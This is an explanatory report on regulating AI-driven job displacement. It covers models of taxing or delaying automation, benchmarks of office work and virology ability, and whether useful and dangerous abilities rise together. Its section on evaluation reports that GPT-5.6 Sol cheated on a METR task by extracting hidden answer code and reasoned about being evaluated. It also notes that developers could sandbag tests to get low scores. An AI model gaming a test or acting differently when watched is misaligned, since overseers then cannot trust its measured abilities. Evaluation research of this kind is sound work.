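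Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive formulas for how large such a tax should be, using effects that economists can measure, chiefly how much robots change wages at different income levels. They estimate that the best tax on industrial robots is a few per cent at most. They also show that the best tax can fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises, because taxing a widely used machine reduces output a lot for each dollar by which it narrows the wage gap. A tax of 3 per cent would not delay an office automation project that cuts costs by half.

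In a 2023 presentation, Beraja and Zorzi point out that both papers assume workers either change jobs without difficulty or cannot change them at all. Both also rely on a government that wants to redistribute income. If workers change jobs slowly and painfully, the right tax may be larger than Costinot and Werning's estimates. Those estimates also concern factory robots, and software that does office work may affect wages differently.

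Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for delay from uncertainty. In their model every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. If a sector would produce $Q_O$ a year with the old technology and $Q_N$ with the new one, and both suit it equally well, it should adopt the new one only when

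$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, $\mu$ is the current estimate of the probability that the technology is disastrous, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which disaster arrives if the technology is disastrous, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up the future losses of a sector that cannot switch back, where $\delta$ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the two technologies. Each year without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and $Q_N$'s lead grows, so more sectors should adopt.

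Acemoglu and Lensman tried this with a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years before it struck, and damages of one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology should be introduced more slowly here because its power to do damage grows faster too. The exact figures depend heavily on the discount rate of 4 per cent. The formula values permanent damage at about 71 times its first-year size at 2.6 per cent growth, but at 500 times at 3.8 per cent, because that growth rate is so close to the discount rate.

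Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment among the possible damages, along with disinformation and cyberattacks. But unemployment fits the 40-year and 60-year cases badly, because those cases assume yearly damage at least as large as everything a sector produces with the new technology. When software replaces a hundred claims handlers, their lost wages will usually be less than the value of the software's work. If damages are smaller than what the sector produces with the technology, gradual adoption is still best, but a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster. An epidemic started with the help of AI fits the large-damage cases much better.

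The model also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. This may be reasonable for misuse, because testers can look for dangerous abilities before an AI system is on sale, but it is doubtful for jobs. Bonin and colleagues could measure what AI did to hiring in Denmark only because some Danish firms had adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning from early adopters might justify experiments in a few sectors.

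### The case for automating quickly

Delaying automation causes a lasting loss of output. Acemoglu and Lensman assume 2 per cent growth with the old technology, and their two growth rates for the new one are 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points higher. After a decade, an economy that adopted the new technology would be 6 per cent larger than one that did not in the first case, and almost 20 per cent larger in the second. A country that started ten years late would stay behind by that proportion for as long as both grew at the same rate. Most of the people who would lose from the delay are workers too, and they would lose as customers, patients and future pensioners.

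The losses from slower automation include lives. Suppose AI could make a drug that saves 50,000 people a year available three years sooner. A three-year delay would then lead to 150,000 deaths. Because the people who died would be hard to identify, it is easy to leave them out of a debate about jobs.

Historical evidence also favours automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology led to continued employment and rising real wages. Ramírez and colleagues expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that large sectors have often shed jobs while the rest of the labour market stayed healthy. If a government had protected every occupation in 1900, millions of people would have stayed on farms, and their descendants would be much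 poorer.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects, much as Bengio and colleagues do, that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will hurt workers. The outcome depends on demand that does not exist yet. A regulator who tried to hold back the harmful tools would stop some that would have raised wages and approve some that replaced people.

Finally, compensation can protect workers as well as delay does, for less money. In the example of the 400,000 posts, the eight-year schedule makes employers pay for an extra 1.2 million years of labour that machines could do. At $50,000 a year, that costs $60 billion. If employers instead cut the posts in two years and gave each of the 310,000 dismissed workers two years' pay, they would spend $31 billion. They would save $29 billion, less the cost of the software, and the workers would lose nothing if they found comparable jobs within two years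 of dismissal. Compensation also goes only to people who need it, whereas a delay also protects the jobs of people who were about to resign.

### What those who would slow it down reply

The argument that restricting AI would mean losing cures is weak against workplace rules, because a laboratory could keep using the same model to look for drugs. Such rules would still reduce output somewhat.

Automation can also hurt workers during the transition even if it raises wages in the long run. A weaver who lost his living in 1812 did not benefit from his grandchildren's higher wages. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation raises productivity, but workers still suffer because the gains come after the years in which they need money.

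The payroll data partly address Smith's objection, because the gap for young workers appeared mainly where people used AI to do tasks outright. A government could therefore monitor how people use AI and act when the data worsened, without having to forecast each tool's effects. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their measure on what people asked the AI model Claude to do, and they warn that such use changes over time. The same model can assist a lawyer and also replace her trainee. Smith's objection remains strong against rules that single out particular tools. It is weaker against a general slowdown, which requires no such forecasts but also holds back the tools that help workers.

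The argument for compensating workers instead of slowing automation is the hardest to answer. Beraja and Zorzi reply that slowing automation still brings important gains even when the government provides generous social insurance. Benefits rarely replace all of a lost income, and a worker who cannot borrow still has to get by until her pay recovers, which can take years. The example of two years' pay avoids this problem by assuming that everyone finds comparable work in time, but many will not if only one worker in seven can move with little retraining.

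Another reply is that work gives people more than pay, as Sanders told the Senate. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy. Sperling wants governments to aim for full employment, since workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. He also wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan does not require slower automation, and a government that held AI back would have less revenue to spend on these jobs.

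Sperling's plan would also reach people whom neither delay nor severance pay would help. A dismissed worker can show a contract and a last payslip, but a graduate whom no insurer hired cannot show that she would have had the job without AI, so it is unclear who should compensate her or how much she has lost. On the evidence so far, most people harmed by AI are in her position. Retraining is open to them, and RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on it, starting in four states. Divided among the 1.5 million missing jobs, $500 million is about $333 each. The partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). These companies have an obvious interest in a remedy that lets them go on selling AI.

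## How can a regulator tell what a model is able to do?

A government that wants to restrict AI by its abilities has to test the models themselves, because job statistics arrive after people have lost work and rarely show which model was responsible. It needs one test for whether a model can replace workers and another for whether it can enable dangerous misuse, and each must give results consistent enough to decide a legal case. Researchers have built tests of both kinds, mostly for other purposes.

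### How researchers test a model's work

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built the best-known test of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American economic output. The occupations were chosen because they have high total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. In one, the supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

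To score a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled deliverables, some by professionals and some by models. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert ranks the model's work at least as high as the professional's. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score 50 per cent if graders never declared a tie, and more if they did. Two experts who grade the same pair agree only 71 per cent of the time. The grading isn't always blind either, because xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name in its work.

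*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole projects, nearly all of which freelancers had already completed. Some were selected from 550 past projects collected from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and the rest came from elsewhere. Each comes with the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version in place of the professional's, and the share that passes is the automation rate. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent.

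A system replaces labour only if it is cheap as well as good, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much a client would save by using the cheapest adequate worker for every project:

$$\text{Saving} = 1-\frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the professional's price for project $i$ and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completes it, or infinity if none does. Suppose a client wants a logo for $200 and an animation for $2,000, and an AI system makes an acceptable logo for $20 but fails at the animation. The automation rate is 50 per cent, but the client saves only 8 per cent of the total price.

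METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, with a bonus for speed or success. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow workers), as the blog emptysqua.re explains in a review of the method. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

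$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of eight hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would complete 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 11 per cent of 64-hour tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a day's work. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. They have become harder to measure as they have grown. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more.

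### Why the scores disagree

| Test | What the model must do | Human time | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce a deliverable from a complete request | 7 hours on average | 84.9 per cent (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Finish a freelance project | 29 hours on average | 15.8 per cent (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Solve a software task | Mostly under 8 hours | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) |

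The gap between the first two rows persists when the same model takes both tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record on GDPval with 84.9 per cent, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On the Remote Labor Index it completed 6.3 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If a law restricted any model that matched professionals on half of a test's tasks, whether it applied to GPT-5.5 would depend on the test.

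Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work each benchmark contains. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge a project by looking or listening. The index therefore contains a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, which models do badly, while GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which they do well. They also mention that the index's freelance projects take people longer, but the July results make this explanation doubtful, because the Center for AI Safety found that the models' success did not fall as human time rose. Models fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a trained musician, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

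A model's score also depends on how its work is judged. One project asked for a floor plan, a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A grader who opened only the picture would have been impressed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save money, and it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the figure from human graders. A regulator who wants absolute scores will have to pay human graders to inspect the work.

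Strict marking can make the best models look almost useless. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, AI agents must search a client's records, find tax issues the client may have missed and prepare the work. An attempt passes only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model, passed on 10.8 per cent of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 4.8 per cent. Surge AI sells data to AI developers and has some interest in showing that they still need it, but the standard is fair for tax, where a single missed item can lead to a fine for the client. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step tasks in business software, against 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison.

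Models may also have learned from GDPval's public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, tested five models on the public set and on an extended set that it keeps private. Grok 4.6's score fell from 86.0 per cent on the public set to 61.8 per cent on the private one, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 85.6 to 62.9 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public set and highest on the private one. The private tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain the change in ranking.

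The newest ranking on GDPval's tasks does not compare models with people. At the end of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The ratings, like those in chess, depend on how often one model's work beats another's. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the three are level. A regulator can learn from this ranking that several companies have equally good models, but not whether any of those models could replace an accountant.

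METR had difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law applied to every model with a horizon above 40 hours, it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if the regulator counted cheating as failure, but it would under either of the other two methods.

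GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work with other people. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, whereas an employee often spends much of the day finding out what a client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the freelance index excludes customer service and tutoring. Neither test therefore includes a phone call with an angry customer, although customer service is one of the occupations in which employment of young Americans has fallen.

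### Testing for help with harm

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tests models on biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. The questions concern dual-use methods, but SecureBio leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and only those. A random guess is right one time in 16 when there are four statements and one time in 1,024 when there are ten.

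Virologists find the test hard too. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 22 per cent and that the leading model of 2025 beat 94 per cent of them. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all.

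A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, though those may have been easier. A regulator who counted refusals as wrong answers would record a very knowledgeable model as harmless, even though someone might later find a way around the refusals. For this reason, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's outer filter for biology switched off. Even then, the model sometimes declined a task and went on to supply part of the solution.

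The test measures a model's knowledge. To measure uplift, Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task. People working with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Those working without it had ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off. All the work took place on computers, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

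AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' accuracy rose from 5 per cent to 28, above the experts' 22. This comparison somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour. Nearly nine in ten of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

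AI helped on every test except a long virology design task, where the AI group scored 53 per cent and the comparison group 58. Everyone attempting the task had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

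Models often did better alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. Some novices evidently rejected good advice or chose badly between conflicting answers. Testing a model alone therefore overstates what a beginner gets from it today, though the difference should shrink as people learn when to trust it.

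### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

An experiment in a real laboratory gave a much less alarming result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt the kinds of procedure needed to work with viruses. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the results, reported in early 2026, about 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

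The two studies used models from roughly the same period, so better AI cannot explain the difference in their results. Hands-on skill probably explains most of it. A model can tell a beginner how to keep a cell culture free of contamination, but the beginner then has to do it every day for weeks with unfamiliar equipment, and may not notice the mistakes she should ask about. For a task done on a computer, a correct answer from the model is most of the work.

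Small improvements in skill also compound over a long procedure. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right. She completes the whole project 8 per cent of the time. If AI raises her chance at each step to 70 per cent, she completes it 17 per cent of the time, about twice as often. A trial with about 75 people in each group could easily miss that difference, because only about six people in one group and 13 in the other would be likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, four or five people in each group succeeded. This result is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

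Neither study included trained biologists, who may matter most. They already have the hands-on skill and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge, which is what the models are best at supplying. GPT-5.5 tended to keep to general concepts, which SecureBio's scientists thought would probably limit its help to novices but might still let experienced people identify obstacles and choose a direction. They based this judgement on about 22 hours of conversation with the model, which is grounds for concern but doesn't measure how much the model would help experienced people.

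### What a score can trigger

A high work score does not show that employers will use the model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate savings by assuming that a professional asks the model, checks the result and does the task herself if it is not good enough. If the task takes her $h$ hours, checking takes $r$ hours and the model succeeds with probability $p$, a single try takes her on average

$$T = r + (1-p)h$$

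She saves time only if $p$ is greater than $r/h$. GDPval's tasks take seven hours on average, and its graders needed slightly more than an hour for each comparison. If the task takes seven hours and checking takes one, the model has to succeed more than one time in seven to save her time. At a success rate of 15 per cent she saves three minutes, and at 85 per cent she saves almost five hours. An accountant who has to redo a calculation to check it saves nothing, however good the model is. Which jobs are at risk therefore depends as much on how long checking takes as on the quality of the work.

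Even when the saving is large, an employer may take on more clients rather than cut staff. Brand and Burnham expect that people using a model with a perfect score on these tests would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. They do not think the model would automate whole professions. If they are right, a law that restricted models by their GDPval score would restrict many that had not displaced any workers.

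A biology score leaves out even more of what a government wants to know, because someone who means to cause an epidemic also needs materials, equipment, practice and time, and must avoid detection. A threshold set at the score of expert virologists also no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. It would have covered Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it would probably cover most of the leading models released since. A regulator could raise the threshold, but nobody knows how much more harm becomes possible when a score rises from 52 per cent to 70.

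Yet the biology score is probably the more defensible trigger. A government can respond to job losses after they appear, but an imperfect test may be the best evidence it will get before an epidemic. The regulatory response also matters, since a false alarm does far less harm if it leads to identity checks than if it leads to a ban.

Developers now publish high scores to attract customers. If the law banned models that scored above a certain level on any of these tests, developers would want low scores, and could get them without changing the model. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents more carefully and gave it better supporting software, its results improved by about five percentage points. A company could leave out these instructions and software. The model may also behave differently when tested, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment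 in which it was being evaluated.

An outside tester depends on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions because of this agreement, but it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need a legal right to the same access, and would need to keep its own restrictions on a model from interfering with testing. The Decoder reported that evaluators had marked only 218 of Fable 5's 240 freelance projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

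All these scores go out of date quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under a year. Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. Early systems had an hour for each project, while those in the July results had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. A model that passed a regulator's test in January could fail it in July without any change to its weights, because someone had written better software around it.

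Tests also go out of date. By February 2026, about 5 per cent of GDPval's public tasks required work as if from a date already past, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025. Those tasks are easier for a model that can look up what happened next. Delay affects uplift studies most, because researchers have to recruit people, train them and wait for them to finish. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, published in 2026, scored 28 per cent on the virology test with help from 2025 models. GPT-5.5, working alone, scored nearly twice that in April 2026.

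## Why do the two kinds of ability rise together?

AI models that do well on tests of office work usually also do well on tests of dangerous knowledge. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set a record on GDPval and outscored every virologist who had taken SecureBio's test. If the two abilities had to rise together, no government could restrict one without restricting the other. But they may have risen together only because companies worked on both, in which case a company could stop working on one.

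### How closely test scores agree

To see whether two tests favour the same models, researchers often calculate a rank correlation. They put the models in order on each test and compare the orders. If $n$ models took both tests and $d_i$ is the number of places between model $i$'s two positions, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

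Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated how closely models' results on pairs of public benchmarks correlate and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

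Some of this agreement arises only because models improve over time. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the later model would beat the earlier one on almost any test. Suppose three models from 2019 and three from 2025 take two tests. Every 2025 model beats every 2019 model on both, but within each year the best model on one test is the worst on the other. The correlation across all six models is 0.54, although it is −1 within each year. A regulator mostly compares models on sale at the same time, so correlations across many years can mislead. Epoch AI also warns that its figures rest on few observations, since it required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

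Principal component analysis gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. The weights are the ones that make these totals capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The totals are called the first component, and the method then finds a second component in the variation that remains. If 12 tests measured 12 unrelated abilities, the first component would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works like a score for general ability.

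Tests of paid work fit the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, four of which stand in for paid work, including GDPval. Across 96 model versions with a score on every test, the average rank correlation was 0.79 and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. Scores on the work tests correlated with scores on the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, which is closely related to the first component. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the main factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to about 60 per cent, so progress over time explains some of the pattern but far from all of it.

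A single score still leaves out a lot about a model's abilities. Zhu could predict a model's work scores slightly better from several factors than from one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight skills. Two models with almost the same popularity rating had very different strengths. The number of skills found depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop adding more, so finding one factor and finding eight conflict less than they seem to.

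The general component may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by release date and compared them on four tests. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent after September 2024, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. The later group contained four models, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline.

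### From general ability to dangerous knowledge

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about misuse because they include few tests of it. Epoch AI's general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and the institute had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability using 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then compared these scores with the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.811 for chemistry. By comparison, ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

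Hazardous knowledge thus seems to follow general ability more closely than one ordinary test follows another. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a score based on 12 tests contains less noise than a score from one. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which raises correlations, as a wide range of release dates does. Still, the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain a link this strong. Similarly, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models and found that predicted biological hazard depended mainly on biological ability rather than on how often models refused, although its measure of hazard partly builds in this result.

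Zhu's data connect work with general ability, and those of Ren and colleagues connect general ability with hazardous knowledge. This doesn't settle how closely work and hazard are connected. Let $a$ be the correlation between work and general ability, and $b$ the correlation between hazard and general ability, in the same group of models. The correlation $r$ between work and hazard can then lie anywhere in the range

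$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8, $r$ can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. A regulator could expect the two abilities to be connected, but the connection might be weak enough to leave many exceptions.

### One underlying ability, or many that companies pay for?

In its essay on general capability, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires its own data and training. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to provide them.

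The history of AI includes both narrow and more general systems. AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned by predicting the next word of ordinary web text, and they beat programs designed for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component is only on the edge of statistical significance, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a little more evidence. Meta's coding model did no better on biology tests than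 open-weight models of similar ability, so its training in code does not seem to have brought extra skill in biology.

If both kinds of ability come from the same general capability, a company that trains a model to be better at accounting also makes it better at virology, even if the company doesn't intend to. A government that capped dangerous ability during training would therefore also limit the office work the model could do. It would have to either let companies build capable models and then control who uses them, or give up that work. Regulators could at least use a general capability score as a simple, rough estimate of how dangerous each model was.

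If the link between the two kinds of ability is contingent, a model has a dangerous ability because a company paid for it. A regulator could look at what data the company bought and which skills it rewarded, and tell it to leave some out. But the regulator would also have to test each dangerous skill separately, because a model with a modest general score might be excellent at one of them. A small company could buy that one skill without building a model large enough to cross a compute threshold. The market wouldn't leave the dangerous skills out by itself, since drug companies will pay for a model that understands viruses.

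The real world is probably somewhere between the two, and exactly where may vary by skill. Experiments on how neural networks learn help explain why.

### How one skill depends on another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied why it can be hard to train a model that is good at only one thing. They trained small neural networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. Four easy tasks covered four positions each, and a hard task covered all 16. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

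This is probably because the easy tasks provide a shortcut. If two of the four groups contain an odd number of ones and the other two an even number, the total is even. A network that can already do the easy tasks only has to combine four answers, while one that starts with the hard task must deal with 16 digits at once.

If language models learn in a similar way, a model probably has to read well, calculate and follow a long series of steps before it can plan an experiment with a virus. Office work requires mostly the same skills, but a bookkeeper never has to know how viruses spread. This gives good reason to expect that a model that can help with biological weapons can also do office work, but much weaker reason to expect the reverse.

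Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two hard tasks, then tried to remove one skill by deleting the neurons, or calculating units, that mattered least to the other. A little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill, because the two tasks shared neurons. How much they shared depended on the network's random starting weights. The researchers could remove the unwanted skill for good when, before deleting any neurons, they retrained the networks with a penalty that favoured using fewer of them.

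They found similar sharing when they tried to turn a small language model from Meta into a specialist in the programming language Python. After retraining, it made little difference whether they had deleted the parts that seemed least important for Python or parts chosen at random. Evidently the model's Python ability was not stored in a separate place, or at least not one their method could find. They did not check which other skills the smaller model had lost.

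Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Their experiments show that a narrow skill can require broad training, but they don't show that virology or accountancy does. They also suggest that developers will find it easier to keep a skill out of a model by filtering the training data than to remove it once it shares neurons with other skills.

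### Which jobs overlap with misuse

The overlap between useful and dangerous ability varies a great deal from one occupation to another.

| Occupation | What an employer pays for | What an attacker could use |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Working out why an experiment with a virus has failed | The same skill |
| Security engineer | Finding flaws in software so that the owner can repair them | The same skill |
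| Programmer | Writing software and correcting its errors | Much of the skill needed to find flaws |
| Translator | Putting a text accurately into another language | Careful reading |
| Bookkeeper | Recording payments and explaining differences | Careful work through many steps |

The skills virologists need for their work can also be used to cause harm. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about SecureBio's test, calls expert help with failed experiments "inherently dual-use". A model that could not give such help would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory. Security engineers also need dual-use skills, because they have to look for weaknesses as an attacker would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes many cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use.

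The abilities an AI needs to replace a translator or bookkeeper overlap with those that enable dangerous misuse mostly in general reasoning. An attacker could use a translation model to translate a laboratory manual, but this would help little because a human translator or an ordinary translation program could already do it. A bookkeeping model's ability to follow long procedures would be more useful to an attacker, but only when combined with knowledge of biology that bookkeeping does not require.

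Far more people work as bookkeepers, clerks and customer service agents than as virologists. If a government could remove only the virology from a model, it would reduce the danger of an epidemic and keep the economic benefits, but it would not protect many jobs. A law against dangerous models that developers could satisfy this way would therefore do little to slow displacement.

Programming is the difficult case because it employs many people, young programmers are among the workers whose employment has fallen, and its central skill is close to that of someone who attacks computer systems.

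### Cybersecurity and cryptography

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at breaking into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one experiment, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a system and had a complete attack by morning.

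Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's skill at exploiting software flaws to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements help it repair flaws. One flaw it found was 27 years old and came from a mistake in how the operating system OpenBSD compares large numbers. Finding it required the same close reading and arithmetic that a programmer would need to find an ordinary error.

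This is strong evidence for a deep connection between programming and hacking, though it comes from the company that sells the model, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Anthropic's statement could also be true if the model was trained heavily on finding errors in programs, which is very similar to finding flaws to attack. The model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, reports large gains on many benchmarks, as one would expect if the improvement was general.

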